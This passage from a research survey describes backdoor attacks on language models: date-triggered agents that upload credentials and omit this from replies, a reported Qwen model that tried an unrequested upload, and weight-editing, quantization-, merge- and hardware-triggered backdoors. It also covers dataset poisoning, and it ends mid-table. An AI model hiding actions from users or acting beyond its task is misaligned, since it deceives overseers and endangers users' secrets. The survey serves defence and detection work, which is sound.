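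Payloads can be a fixed piece of text, a slanted answer, insecure code or an end to the model's refusals, but somebody still has to read or use the output. A tool call, which is a structured command to do something like edit a file or contact a server, is more dangerous because the agent's software carries it out at once with whatever permissions the agent has. This kind of payload can also be cheap to plant. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a demonstration in which the company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 training a model to make a coding agent send away a project's secret settings. The company reported 100% activation and no false triggers on clean prompts.

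### SilentCall

Pallakonda and colleagues built an agent that works normally until the system date reaches 2026 and then steals its user's credentials. They had language models write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software tasks by running shell commands. In the clean copy of each conversation, the system message gave a year between 2018 and 2025. In the poisoned copy, the year was 2026, and the assistant ran one extra command to upload the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

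The experimenters trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights on 3,181 such pairs and tested them on other conversations. They also trained a clean twin of each model on the clean copies alone. The table gives results for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Correct tool calls, clean twin | Correct tool calls, backdoored model | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
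|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7% | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5% | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The researchers also tried a second training stage that rewarded the theft only when the trigger was present. It changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an attacker can skip this stage.

At greedy decoding, the models never mentioned the upload in their replies. The second stage of training gave a higher reward for replies that hid it, but models trained only on the first stage never mentioned it either. They had learned this from the poisoned conversations, each of which ended with the reply from the clean version, describing only the work the user had asked for. The original Qwen model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. In 95–97% of cases, the backdoored models made the malicious call alongside the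 one the user wanted, so a person skimming the agent's activity would see it next to legitimate work.

#### How many examples it takes

Pallakonda and colleagues then trained the 4B model 161 times with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed one, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack. This agrees with earlier work by Souly and colleagues, who needed only about 250 poisoned documents for a simpler payload.

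Near the threshold, how well the backdoor worked depended on the random seed. Four runs that differed only in their seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, although their final losses were within 0.007 of each other. A malicious publisher can therefore train several copies and upload one whose backdoor works.

Clean examples in the training data keep the backdoor hidden. Among models with an installed backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones produced the payload on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones stayed within that limit, and models of this kind are easy to catch in normal use. The need for clean examples does little to constrain a publisher, who can generate as many as he likes.

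#### Four ways to look for it

The researchers tested four methods of detection, which need very different kinds of access.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call, with a false positive rate of 1.73% |
| Sample the model at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Payload on 2–4% of ordinary prompts, never from the clean twin |
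| Measure how far the weights moved from the base model | The base model and the recipe for training a clean twin | Moved 2.20 times as far as the twin (4B) and 1.46 times (8B) |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean twin | No reliable difference |

The check on tool calls has two stages. A small classifier sorts the calls by danger, and a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the most suspicious ones. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. With the second stage, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would have three or four blocked by mistake.

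All the malicious calls in these tests carried the same payload, so a 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor recognised a single command across thousands of conversations. Its performance against other commands is unknown. It is encouraging that the classifier had not seen this payload in training, but uploading every environment variable to outside storage is unusually blatant behaviour for an agent.

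Sampling at high temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, and it sometimes produces the payload without the trigger. The researchers found the payload by searching for text they knew it contained, but a team reusing the model would not know what text to search for. Comparing weights requires the publisher's true training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate.

The benchmarks failed to reveal the backdoors because they measure ordinary use, without the trigger. Many teams choose models by scores on such benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, the backdoored 8B model and its twin scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, which tests how a model handles safe and unsafe requests, the backdoored models did better than their twins.

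### What further training leaves in place

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues asked whether a developer could train a backdoor away without knowing it was there. For *Sleeper Agents*, they trained models to write vulnerable code instead of secure code when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. According to Haryati and Zychlinski, the behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

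A backdoor can survive safety training when none of the safety examples contain the trigger, probably because the model already answers those examples well. The loss on them is then low, so training does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so their experiment tests how long a backdoor lasts and doesn't show how often real models have one.

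*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning data, and that a defender can sometimes get them to repeat it. Other researchers extended the attack from text to actions, as in SilentCall, and to models that reason at length before they act.

Kerkoporta is the most detailed study of the reasoning case. Syros and colleagues backdoored Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights and gave them long coding tasks. The payloads wiped the working folder, leaked every command the user typed, or opened the machine to remote control. The backdoor made the models worse at coding at first, so the researchers added a few steps of reinforcement learning, rewarding the models when their solutions to clean coding tasks passed the tests. The scores below are for TerminalBench-Lite, a set of terminal tasks.

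| Model and stage | Coding score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | – |
| 4B, after planting | 24.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 further steps | 35.6% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | – |
| 9B, after planting | 35.8% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 further steps | 36.5% | 83.8% |

The smaller model ended up better than the original on this test, which gives people a reason to download it, while the larger one recovered little of the performance it had lost. Both kept their backdoors, but the training lasted only 12 or 22 steps, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a backdoor would survive if a team fine-tuned a downloaded model for days.

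The attack needed a lot of poisoned data to work in repositories unlike those used in training. It never succeeded there when the number of poisoned examples was 10% or less of the roughly 2,400 clean ones. At 25% (about 600 poisoned examples), it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time, and at 50% (about 1,200), it succeeded 84.1% to 94.8% of the time. SilentCall's threshold falls between these two counts. But Syros and colleagues kept the clean set at one size, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

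Kerkoporta's training examples made the model acknowledge the trigger in its written reasoning before acting on it. When the researchers removed those acknowledgements, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Somebody reading the reasoning could therefore have caught the attack. This check may not keep working, because Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

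The backdoor's success rate also depended on the agent software. The researchers wrote their poisoned examples for Claude Code, where the rate averaged 97.0% and 91.0% for the two models. In OpenAI's Codex, which formats shell commands differently, the rates fell to 37.3% and 63.0% without further training. A team that tests a model in one program and deploys it in another may therefore miss a backdoor that works only in the second.

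Three of the Kerkoporta researchers also helped write a warning that Microsoft published on 12 November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

### Changing a few weights directly

An attacker who starts from somebody else's finished model doesn't have to retrain it. Model editing changes a small part of the weights to alter one association. A layer in a language model multiplies an incoming vector by a weight matrix W. Suppose the trigger produces the vector k, and the attacker wants the layer to output v* when it appears. In its simplest form the edit is

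W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any vector x at right angles to k, kᵀx is zero and W′x equals Wx, so the layer's output is unchanged. Real vectors overlap a little, and the edit disturbs other inputs in proportion to the overlap. A rare trigger helps because its vector can be made to overlap little with those of common text. Practical methods also add corrections to preserve the layer's output on ordinary inputs.

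BadEdit and MEGen are two attacks of this kind from 2024 and 2025. The security company Synacktiv has built a tool for the same purpose, aimed at models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Its example is a model that writes insecure code whenever a chosen name appears in a programming request.

A newer attack takes advantage of a change in how developers build models. Some recent models contain a large table of learned values, which they look up according to the last few words of the text. If e is the value retrieved and h is the model's internal state at that point, the model adds roughly

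Δh = α · We, with α between 0 and 1

where α is a gate that depends on both h and e. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, the team behind the chat-template experiments, altered only this memory system and left the rest of the model exactly as it was. They still used training to find the new values, but restricted it to a tiny part of the weights.

In a small test model with 14.2 million weights, the attack success rate was 96.6% and the false trigger rate was 0.1%. When the researchers forced the gates shut over the trigger, the success rate fell to 0.32%, which shows that the backdoor worked through the memory. They then changed 0.019% of the 176 billion weights in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next so that the trigger would stop the model from refusing requests. On 115 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the altered model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and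 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from AdvBench, a separately altered copy complied 64.0% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

These success rates are far below SilentCall's. Ordinary performance fell only slightly, with the AdvBench copy answering 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original. Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that compares every part of the model with a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered copy. A checksum of the whole download would also detect the change, but checking only the main weights could miss it.

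### Base models that capture a team's data

A hostile base model can also target the team that fine-tunes it. Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024 that a publisher can engineer a model's weights to steal the data on which somebody later trains it. The basic arithmetic is simple. Take one unit in the network that computes z = w·x + b from an input x, and let g be the rate at which the loss changes with z. A step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes the unit by

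Δw = −ηgx and Δb = −ηg

Dividing the weight change Δw by the bias change Δb gives the input x, so the training step has written a copy of the input into the weights. Normally, thousands of later steps blur the copy. A publisher who wants to keep the copy has to set up the unit so that very few examples activate it and it stops responding after the first.

The attacker then has to read the result, most easily by downloading the team's fine-tuned model. A payroll company that publishes its adapted model could therefore give away salary records, even if the model never repeats one in conversation. The attack needs no trigger in any prompt, and monitoring the model's replies or tool calls wouldn't reveal the copying.

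### What people have found outside laboratories

As far as public reports show, researchers planted all the confirmed backdoors in language-model weights. The malicious uploads found on hubs in 2026 relied instead on code, templates and hidden files, which take less effort than tampering with weights. Several incidents have raised suspicions about weights, but none establishes that a developer planted anything.

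On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, reported that the official version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the task was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then looked through a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the model had been downloaded more than three million times and that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

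The details don't fit a backdoor well. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and rerunning the same prompt produced a normal answer. A planted trigger would normally work more than once. The model also tried to send a placeholder, not any secrets. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the destinations varied, whereas SilentCall's payload always used one address. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought training was the more likely cause. An accidental upload would still do the same damage to a team with real credentials on the machine.

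In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This behaviour is conditional, but it could have arisen without anyone planting it. Developers in China train their models to follow the government's line, and CrowdStrike suggested that the weaker code could be a side effect of this training.

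A year later, a study of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder found a similar pattern. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports that the applications it wrote were 19% more likely to be open to attack when the request named a US defence contractor instead of a Chinese one. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the rates as 70% for the US contractor and 59% for the Chinese one, compared with SilentCall's rates of above 99% and below 1%. An attacker would gain little from a trigger that raises the share of vulnerable applications by 11 points when most are vulnerable anyway, though a contractor has good reason to avoid the model.

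Luria's company, Hirundo, sells a service that removes such behaviour. Hirundo found no gap after removing the model's political alignment, which Luria describes as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. He is probably right, but this doesn't show whether the vulnerability was deliberate, because behaviour learned by accident is also in the weights.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, since people can download it, rename it and build it into other products. The report warns that Chinese models may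 behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That description fits a planted backdoor like SilentCall and the gap in Qwen3-Coder's work equally well.

The committees used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. None of the three immediately replied to questions about the report, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and one assistant there handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Local hosting means that customers' messages don't have to pass through the developer's servers, but it would not remove a backdoor from the weights.

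## Backdoors that stay inactive until the model is compressed, merged or moved to other hardware

The model a team deploys often differs slightly from the one it tested. A team may test the full-precision weights on a rented server, then ship a quantized copy, merge in a second model or move the product to cheaper chips. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, call this the validation–deployment gap. Researchers have built backdoors triggered by these changes, so the tested version behaves well but the version customers use does not.

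### How rounding can bring back a harmful model

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. Many different weights round to the same value, and an attacker can choose which of them to publish.

In a hypothetical example, compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. The attacker trains a harmful model by ordinary fine-tuning, and one weight ends up at 0.23, which rounds to 0.2, as does any value between 0.15 and 0.25. He then trains the harmful behaviour away, but whenever a weight leaves its rounding interval, he moves it back just inside the edge. If this training pushes the weight down to 0.12, he resets it to 0.151, which still rounds to 0.2.

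| Version | Weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful model | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Cleaned up within the interval (published) | 0.151 | 0.2 |
| Cleaned up without the limit | 0.12 | 0.1 |

For a grid with step s, a weight w rounds to ŵ = s · round(w/s), and the attacker keeps it within

ŵ − s/2 < w < ŵ + s/2

Changing one weight by 0.08 does almost nothing, but small changes to billions of weights can make the full-precision model behave well until rounding undoes them all at once.

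*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated backdoors that quantization activates in image classifiers, though the image also had to contain a trigger. On one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked 9–29% of the time at full precision and 96–100% of the time at 4 bits. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models and removed the need for a trigger in the input, so the quantized model misbehaves on ordinary requests.

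One test measured how often StarCoder-3b, a coding model, avoided four kinds of security flaw in Python. The original model wrote secure code 70.5% of the time. The attacked version did so 82.6% of the time at full precision but only 2.8% after 8-bit quantization, so a team comparing the two at full precision would have preferred the attacked one. In another test, an attacked Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its replies before quantization and in up to 74.7% afterward.

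That method worked only for simple kinds of quantization, in which an attacker can calculate the exact interval for each weight. The most widely used GGUF formats search for the best grid for each small block of weights, so every weight affects how the others in its block round. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) got around this by letting most weights move only towards their rounded values. In the example, 0.23 could fall to 0.2 but no further. This doesn't guarantee the same result after rounding, but it preserved enough of the harmful model for the attack to work.

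An attacked Llama-3.1-8B wrote secure code 99.9% of the time at full precision but 20.0% of the time in a common 4-bit GGUF format, compared with 71.5% for the original model. After quantization, the attacked model scored 64.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is 1.3 points below the original's full-precision score. A single upload could target nine GGUF formats at once, with secure-code rates between 11.3% and 44.4%. In an attack designed to make Qwen2.5-3B answer harmful requests, the model complied with 8.0% of them before quantization and 93.7% after.

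The person who makes the GGUF copy may be innocent, since volunteers often quantize other people's models and upload the results. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature on the original weights doesn't cover the copy. They examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded all the settings needed to recreate the file exactly. Better records would expose someone who tampered with a model while quantizing it, but not a malicious original, because honest quantization would produce the same harmful file every time.

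Quantizing a model with a method the attacker didn't expect only sometimes protects against the attack. Dardini and colleagues built translation models that swapped "enemy" and "ally" in up to 85.02% of artificial military messages after quantization, but never at full precision. Whether the attack survived a different quantization method depended on the method and the model, and the number of bits alone didn't predict it.

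### Repairing the rounded model

A simple defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. The published weight in the example, 0.151, is so close to the edge of its interval that a little noise can make it round to 0.1, the direction in which the clean-up training pushed it. In the 2024 experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the secure-code rate of a quantized Phi-2 from 18.5% to 97.5%, but ten times as much noise cut the model's score on a coding test from 43.6% to 13.8%. The right amount also varies between models. In the 2025 experiments, a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen2.5-3B needed 0.001. A team that doesn't know what the attack does can't easily tell when it has added enough noise.

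*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) proposes a repair that doesn't require this knowledge. It runs harmless text through the quantized model and compares each layer's output under the rounded weights with its output under the original weights. It finds the directions in which rounding changes the output most and adds a correction that restores the full-precision result along them. The table compares ReQOR with noise and three other recent defences (QVec, QuantGuard and FlipGuard) on Qwen2.5-3B. The middle column gives results for the strongest of three attacks that made the model answer harmful requests.

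| Version of the model | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| Quantized, no defence | 88.2% | 60.7% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 33.1% | 61.8% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| QVec | 0.0% | 55.2% |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 61.1% |
| FlipGuard | 22.7% | 57.9% |
| ReQOR, compact version | 2.4% | 62.4% |
| ReQOR, full version | 0.0% | 63.7% |

Noise at the right level blocks this attack about as well as ReQOR does, though it leaves the model somewhat less capable. ReQOR has a clearer advantage against a newer attack, which plants a few extreme weights that stretch the quantization grid until neighbouring weights round to zero. Seo and colleagues report that the older defences largely failed against this attack, while ReQOR still greatly reduced its success. The compact version of ReQOR adds about 3.2% to the model's memory use. Noise and ReQOR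 both require the full-precision weights, so a team that has downloaded only a GGUF file can use neither. ReQOR also uses the full-precision model as its standard of good behaviour, so it would restore an ordinary backdoor in that model.

### An adapter that waits for a quantized base

In the attacks above, the victim has to download a malicious base model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, used only an adapter. With the usual notation, W for a weight matrix and BA for the adapter, a layer computes

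(W + BA)x at full precision, and (Q(W) + BA)x after quantization

where Q(W) is the rounded matrix. Anyone can work out the difference Q(W) − W by quantizing the public base model. The researchers trained the adapter on both versions of the base. Its target was always the correct answer at full precision, and a wrong answer on one chosen topic after quantization.

One backdoored adapter turned Llama-3.1-8B into a content filter. At full precision, it labelled 7.3% of requests about a restricted subject as safe, the same share as the clean adapter it imitated. When the base model was quantized to 4 bits by a common method, the share rose to 70.7%, compared with 7.7% for the clean adapter. Across five quantization methods, the backdoored adapter's share ranged from 47.7% to 94.0%. Similar backdoored adapters for judging financial news and choosing software functions succeeded at least 88% of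 the time.

The function-choosing adapter was less precise with one quantization method, where it also picked the attacker's function for 14% of requests outside the target group. A team might notice this in normal use.

### Merging two models that seem safe

Merging combines models without further training. Several models fine-tuned from the same base each differ from it by some set of changes, and a simple merge adds the changes together:

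merged weights = base + λ(change₁ + change₂ + …)

The number λ controls how strongly they apply. A team might merge a coding model with a multilingual one, or add a model advertised as especially safe.

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes SMOKE, an attack in which the attacker advertises a malicious model as safe. The model is designed to refuse harmful requests when used alone, even if they contain a trigger phrase, but to comply with triggered requests after it is merged with another model. The attacker doesn't know which model the victim will use for the merge, so each training step adds a small change to the weights to stand in for it. SMOKE adjusts this change to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate, then trains the model so that the backdoor works anyway. The finished model's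 weights lie just inside the range where it refuses, and merging pushes them out of that range.

Without the adjustment, random changes worked much less well, and the merged Llama complied with at most 12.5% of triggered requests. The table shows results for the full method, tested on 120 harmful requests with three ways of merging and one or two partner models.

| Base model | Complied alone, with trigger | Complied after merging, no trigger | Complied after merging, with trigger |
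|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 8.3–17.5% | 90.8–94.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2.5–4.2% | 85.8–89.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 93.3–95.8% |

The Llama results contain a warning sign, because merges without the malicious model complied with only about 2.5% of untriggered requests. The Qwen results contain no such sign. BEAT, a detector that looks for triggered prompts, scored 50–57% on the malicious models alone and 94–100% after merging, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. A hub that used BEAT to scan each model separately would therefore miss a backdoor that BEAT can find in the merged model.

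### The same weights on different chips

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives 0.8, and the machine then rounds 100.8 up to 101. Chips divide the sums inside a language model among their processors in different ways, so the same weights give very slightly different results on different chips. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) used such differences to make image classifiers misjudge selected inputs on particular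 devices. A team could then test the model on those inputs on its development machines and find nothing wrong.

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models and to any input. They left the first eight layers of Qwen3-4B unchanged, because altering those layers would also alter the tiny differences the backdoor relies on. They then trained one adapter to enlarge those differences, so that by layer 14 the model's internal state showed which chip it was running on. They trained a second adapter to choose the output based on the chip. Both adapters become part of the published weights.

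The first test payload was an invisible character that identified the platform. The model chose the right character 92% of the time between two closely related NVIDIA chips, the H200 and H100, and 98% of the time among an NVIDIA H200, a Google TPU and an Amazon processor. For the second payload, the researchers trained the larger Qwen3-8B to write insecure code when it ran on an NVIDIA A100. It did so in 49.0% of test cases on the A100 and 15.7% on an H200, compared with 11.8% before they added the payload. The gap is large, but the rate on the A100 varied by about nine percentage points between runs, and the attack is much less reliable than the quantization attacks.

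FloatDoor is also fragile. Removing the smallest 10% of the weights, or doing all calculations in 32-bit precision, cut its success at identifying the platform from 100% to below 1% and changed benchmark scores by less than a point. Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker might train the backdoor to withstand these defences. They ran the model on one request at a time, but busy servers process requests in groups, which can change the order of addition again, so the attack may work less well in production.

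*Weight2Shell*, which the security company CertiK published on 25 November 2026, uses a different numerical effect. Computers store numbers very close to zero in a special form, called subnormal, but some systems replace them with zero. *Weight2Shell* describes 4,096 trials that each doubled such a number, either 2⁻¹³⁰ or its negative. An NVIDIA A100 gave the right answer every time, while an Apple Mac always returned zero.

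The researchers first taught a Qwen model to ask for a command to be run, then trained part of it to suppress the request. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that the suppression depends on a tiny value that stays nonzero on the NVIDIA chip but becomes zero on the Mac. In the demonstration, the same greeting to the coding agent Codex produced a polite reply when the model ran on the A100 but opened Calculator when it ran on the Mac. The two sets of weight files had identical checksums. CertiK also used the method to change whether a model refused a request.

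The model's request had an effect only because Codex already had permission to run commands. The attack also depends on how the software on each machine treats subnormal numbers, so an update could switch it on or off. Using 32-bit precision stopped FloatDoor but may not stop this attack, because 2⁻¹³⁰ is subnormal in that format too.

### Testing the version that will run

A team needs to test the exact combination it will ship, including the quantized file, the adapters, the merge, the software and the chip, and to repeat the test when any of them changes. Three quantized versions on two kinds of chip make six combinations to test. Loose and colleagues also cite backdoors that activate when a compiler optimises the model or when the team fine-tunes it, so the results of a careful check on the downloaded model can stop being valid before the product is finished.

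It helps to run the same questions on the model before and after the change. Li and colleagues propose counting, for each subject, the answers that were acceptable before quantization and unacceptable after it. Suppose a content filter gets 1,000 test requests, 50 of them about illegal drugs, and quantization makes it wrongly approve 35 of those 50. Overall accuracy falls by only 3.5 points, which could be mistaken for the normal effect of rounding, but the filter now fails on 70% of the drug requests. The method can't reveal a change in a subject the test questions don't cover.

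Retesting is most useful against quantization backdoors that need no trigger phrase, since their effects appear in ordinary use. A general-knowledge benchmark is not enough, as the attacked Llama's MMLU score shows, so the tests have to cover behavior such as secure coding and refusals. Retesting helps less against SMOKE, because the merged model's backdoor still activates only on a phrase that the team doesn't know.

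No public report describes any of these attacks outside a laboratory. But few people compare a model before and after it is compressed, merged or moved to other hardware, so such an attack could easily go unnoticed.

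## How planted examples in a dataset corrupt the models trained on it

Nearly every attack described so far requires the victim to download a tampered model or adapter. But an attacker can also plant examples in data that other people collect, and leave the training to honest developers or teams that reuse models. He has less control than a hostile publisher because he can't choose the model or the training settings. But he doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a stranger's model, since a reputable company may train the backdoor into its own.

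### How poison gets into a dataset

The simplest way to plant examples in a dataset is to contribute them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, assumed an outside supplier who controls 1% of a fine-tuning dataset, or 364 instructions. They rewrote those instructions in a strong emotional tone and replaced the replies with a single reply the attacker had chosen. Models trained on the altered dataset gave that reply to more than 98% of new instructions written in the same tone. Because the trigger was a tone, not a phrase, a search for repeated strings would not have found it.

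An attacker can also poison a dataset whose publisher accepts no contributions. Large image datasets often contain only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing the images would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. If the domain name in an address has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different image at that address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of every such dataset they studied. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000.

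The attacker can't change the captions, but he can choose domains whose captions suit him. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or one in 400,000. The resulting model mistook a chosen image for something else 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests to them. The logs showed that they could have poisoned over 800 dataset downloads in six months.

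Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made. The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. Roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

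Since 2023, six of the datasets have added a cryptographic hash for each image, and the most popular download tool can reject an image that doesn't match. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also rejects many harmless images, because websites constantly resize and re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a team that required exact matches would discard 62% of the images it could still download. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that moderators' corrections could reach it. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem.

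Attackers can also plant examples in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They can poison the training data for agents too, because developers often train agents on recordings of other agents at work, and a hostile web page can influence what those recordings contain.

### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Researchers used to measure the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it needed. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the text, larger models are safer because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

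Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token and is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200.

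The share of the training text for the largest model follows from the paper's figures:

13 billion weights × 20 tokens = 260 billion tokens

250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The 250 poisoned documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training text. They made up about one in 29,000 (0.0035%) of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

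This comparison alone doesn't prove that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, because larger models also learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes again on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and the results hardly changed. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

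Gibberish was a convenient payload because Souly and colleagues could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. It is also about the simplest behaviour a model could learn. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that produces an assistant, or whether a more complicated payload needs more documents. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch languages weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

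### Poisoning an agent before it becomes one

For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs shell commands, training it first to imitate good replies, then to prefer better replies to worse ones, and finally to earn rewards for completed tasks. The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, which changes what the command does even after the model is in use.

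The researchers compared two kinds of poison, demonstrations and statements. Demonstrations were imitation chat logs in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Statements were ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that mentioned as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could already be on the victim's machine. The table gives attack success rates after all three clean stages. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times. In the 32-try columns, a prompt counts as a success if the command appeared in at least one of those runs.

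| Trigger | Model | Statements, 32 tries | Statements, single try | Demonstrations, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
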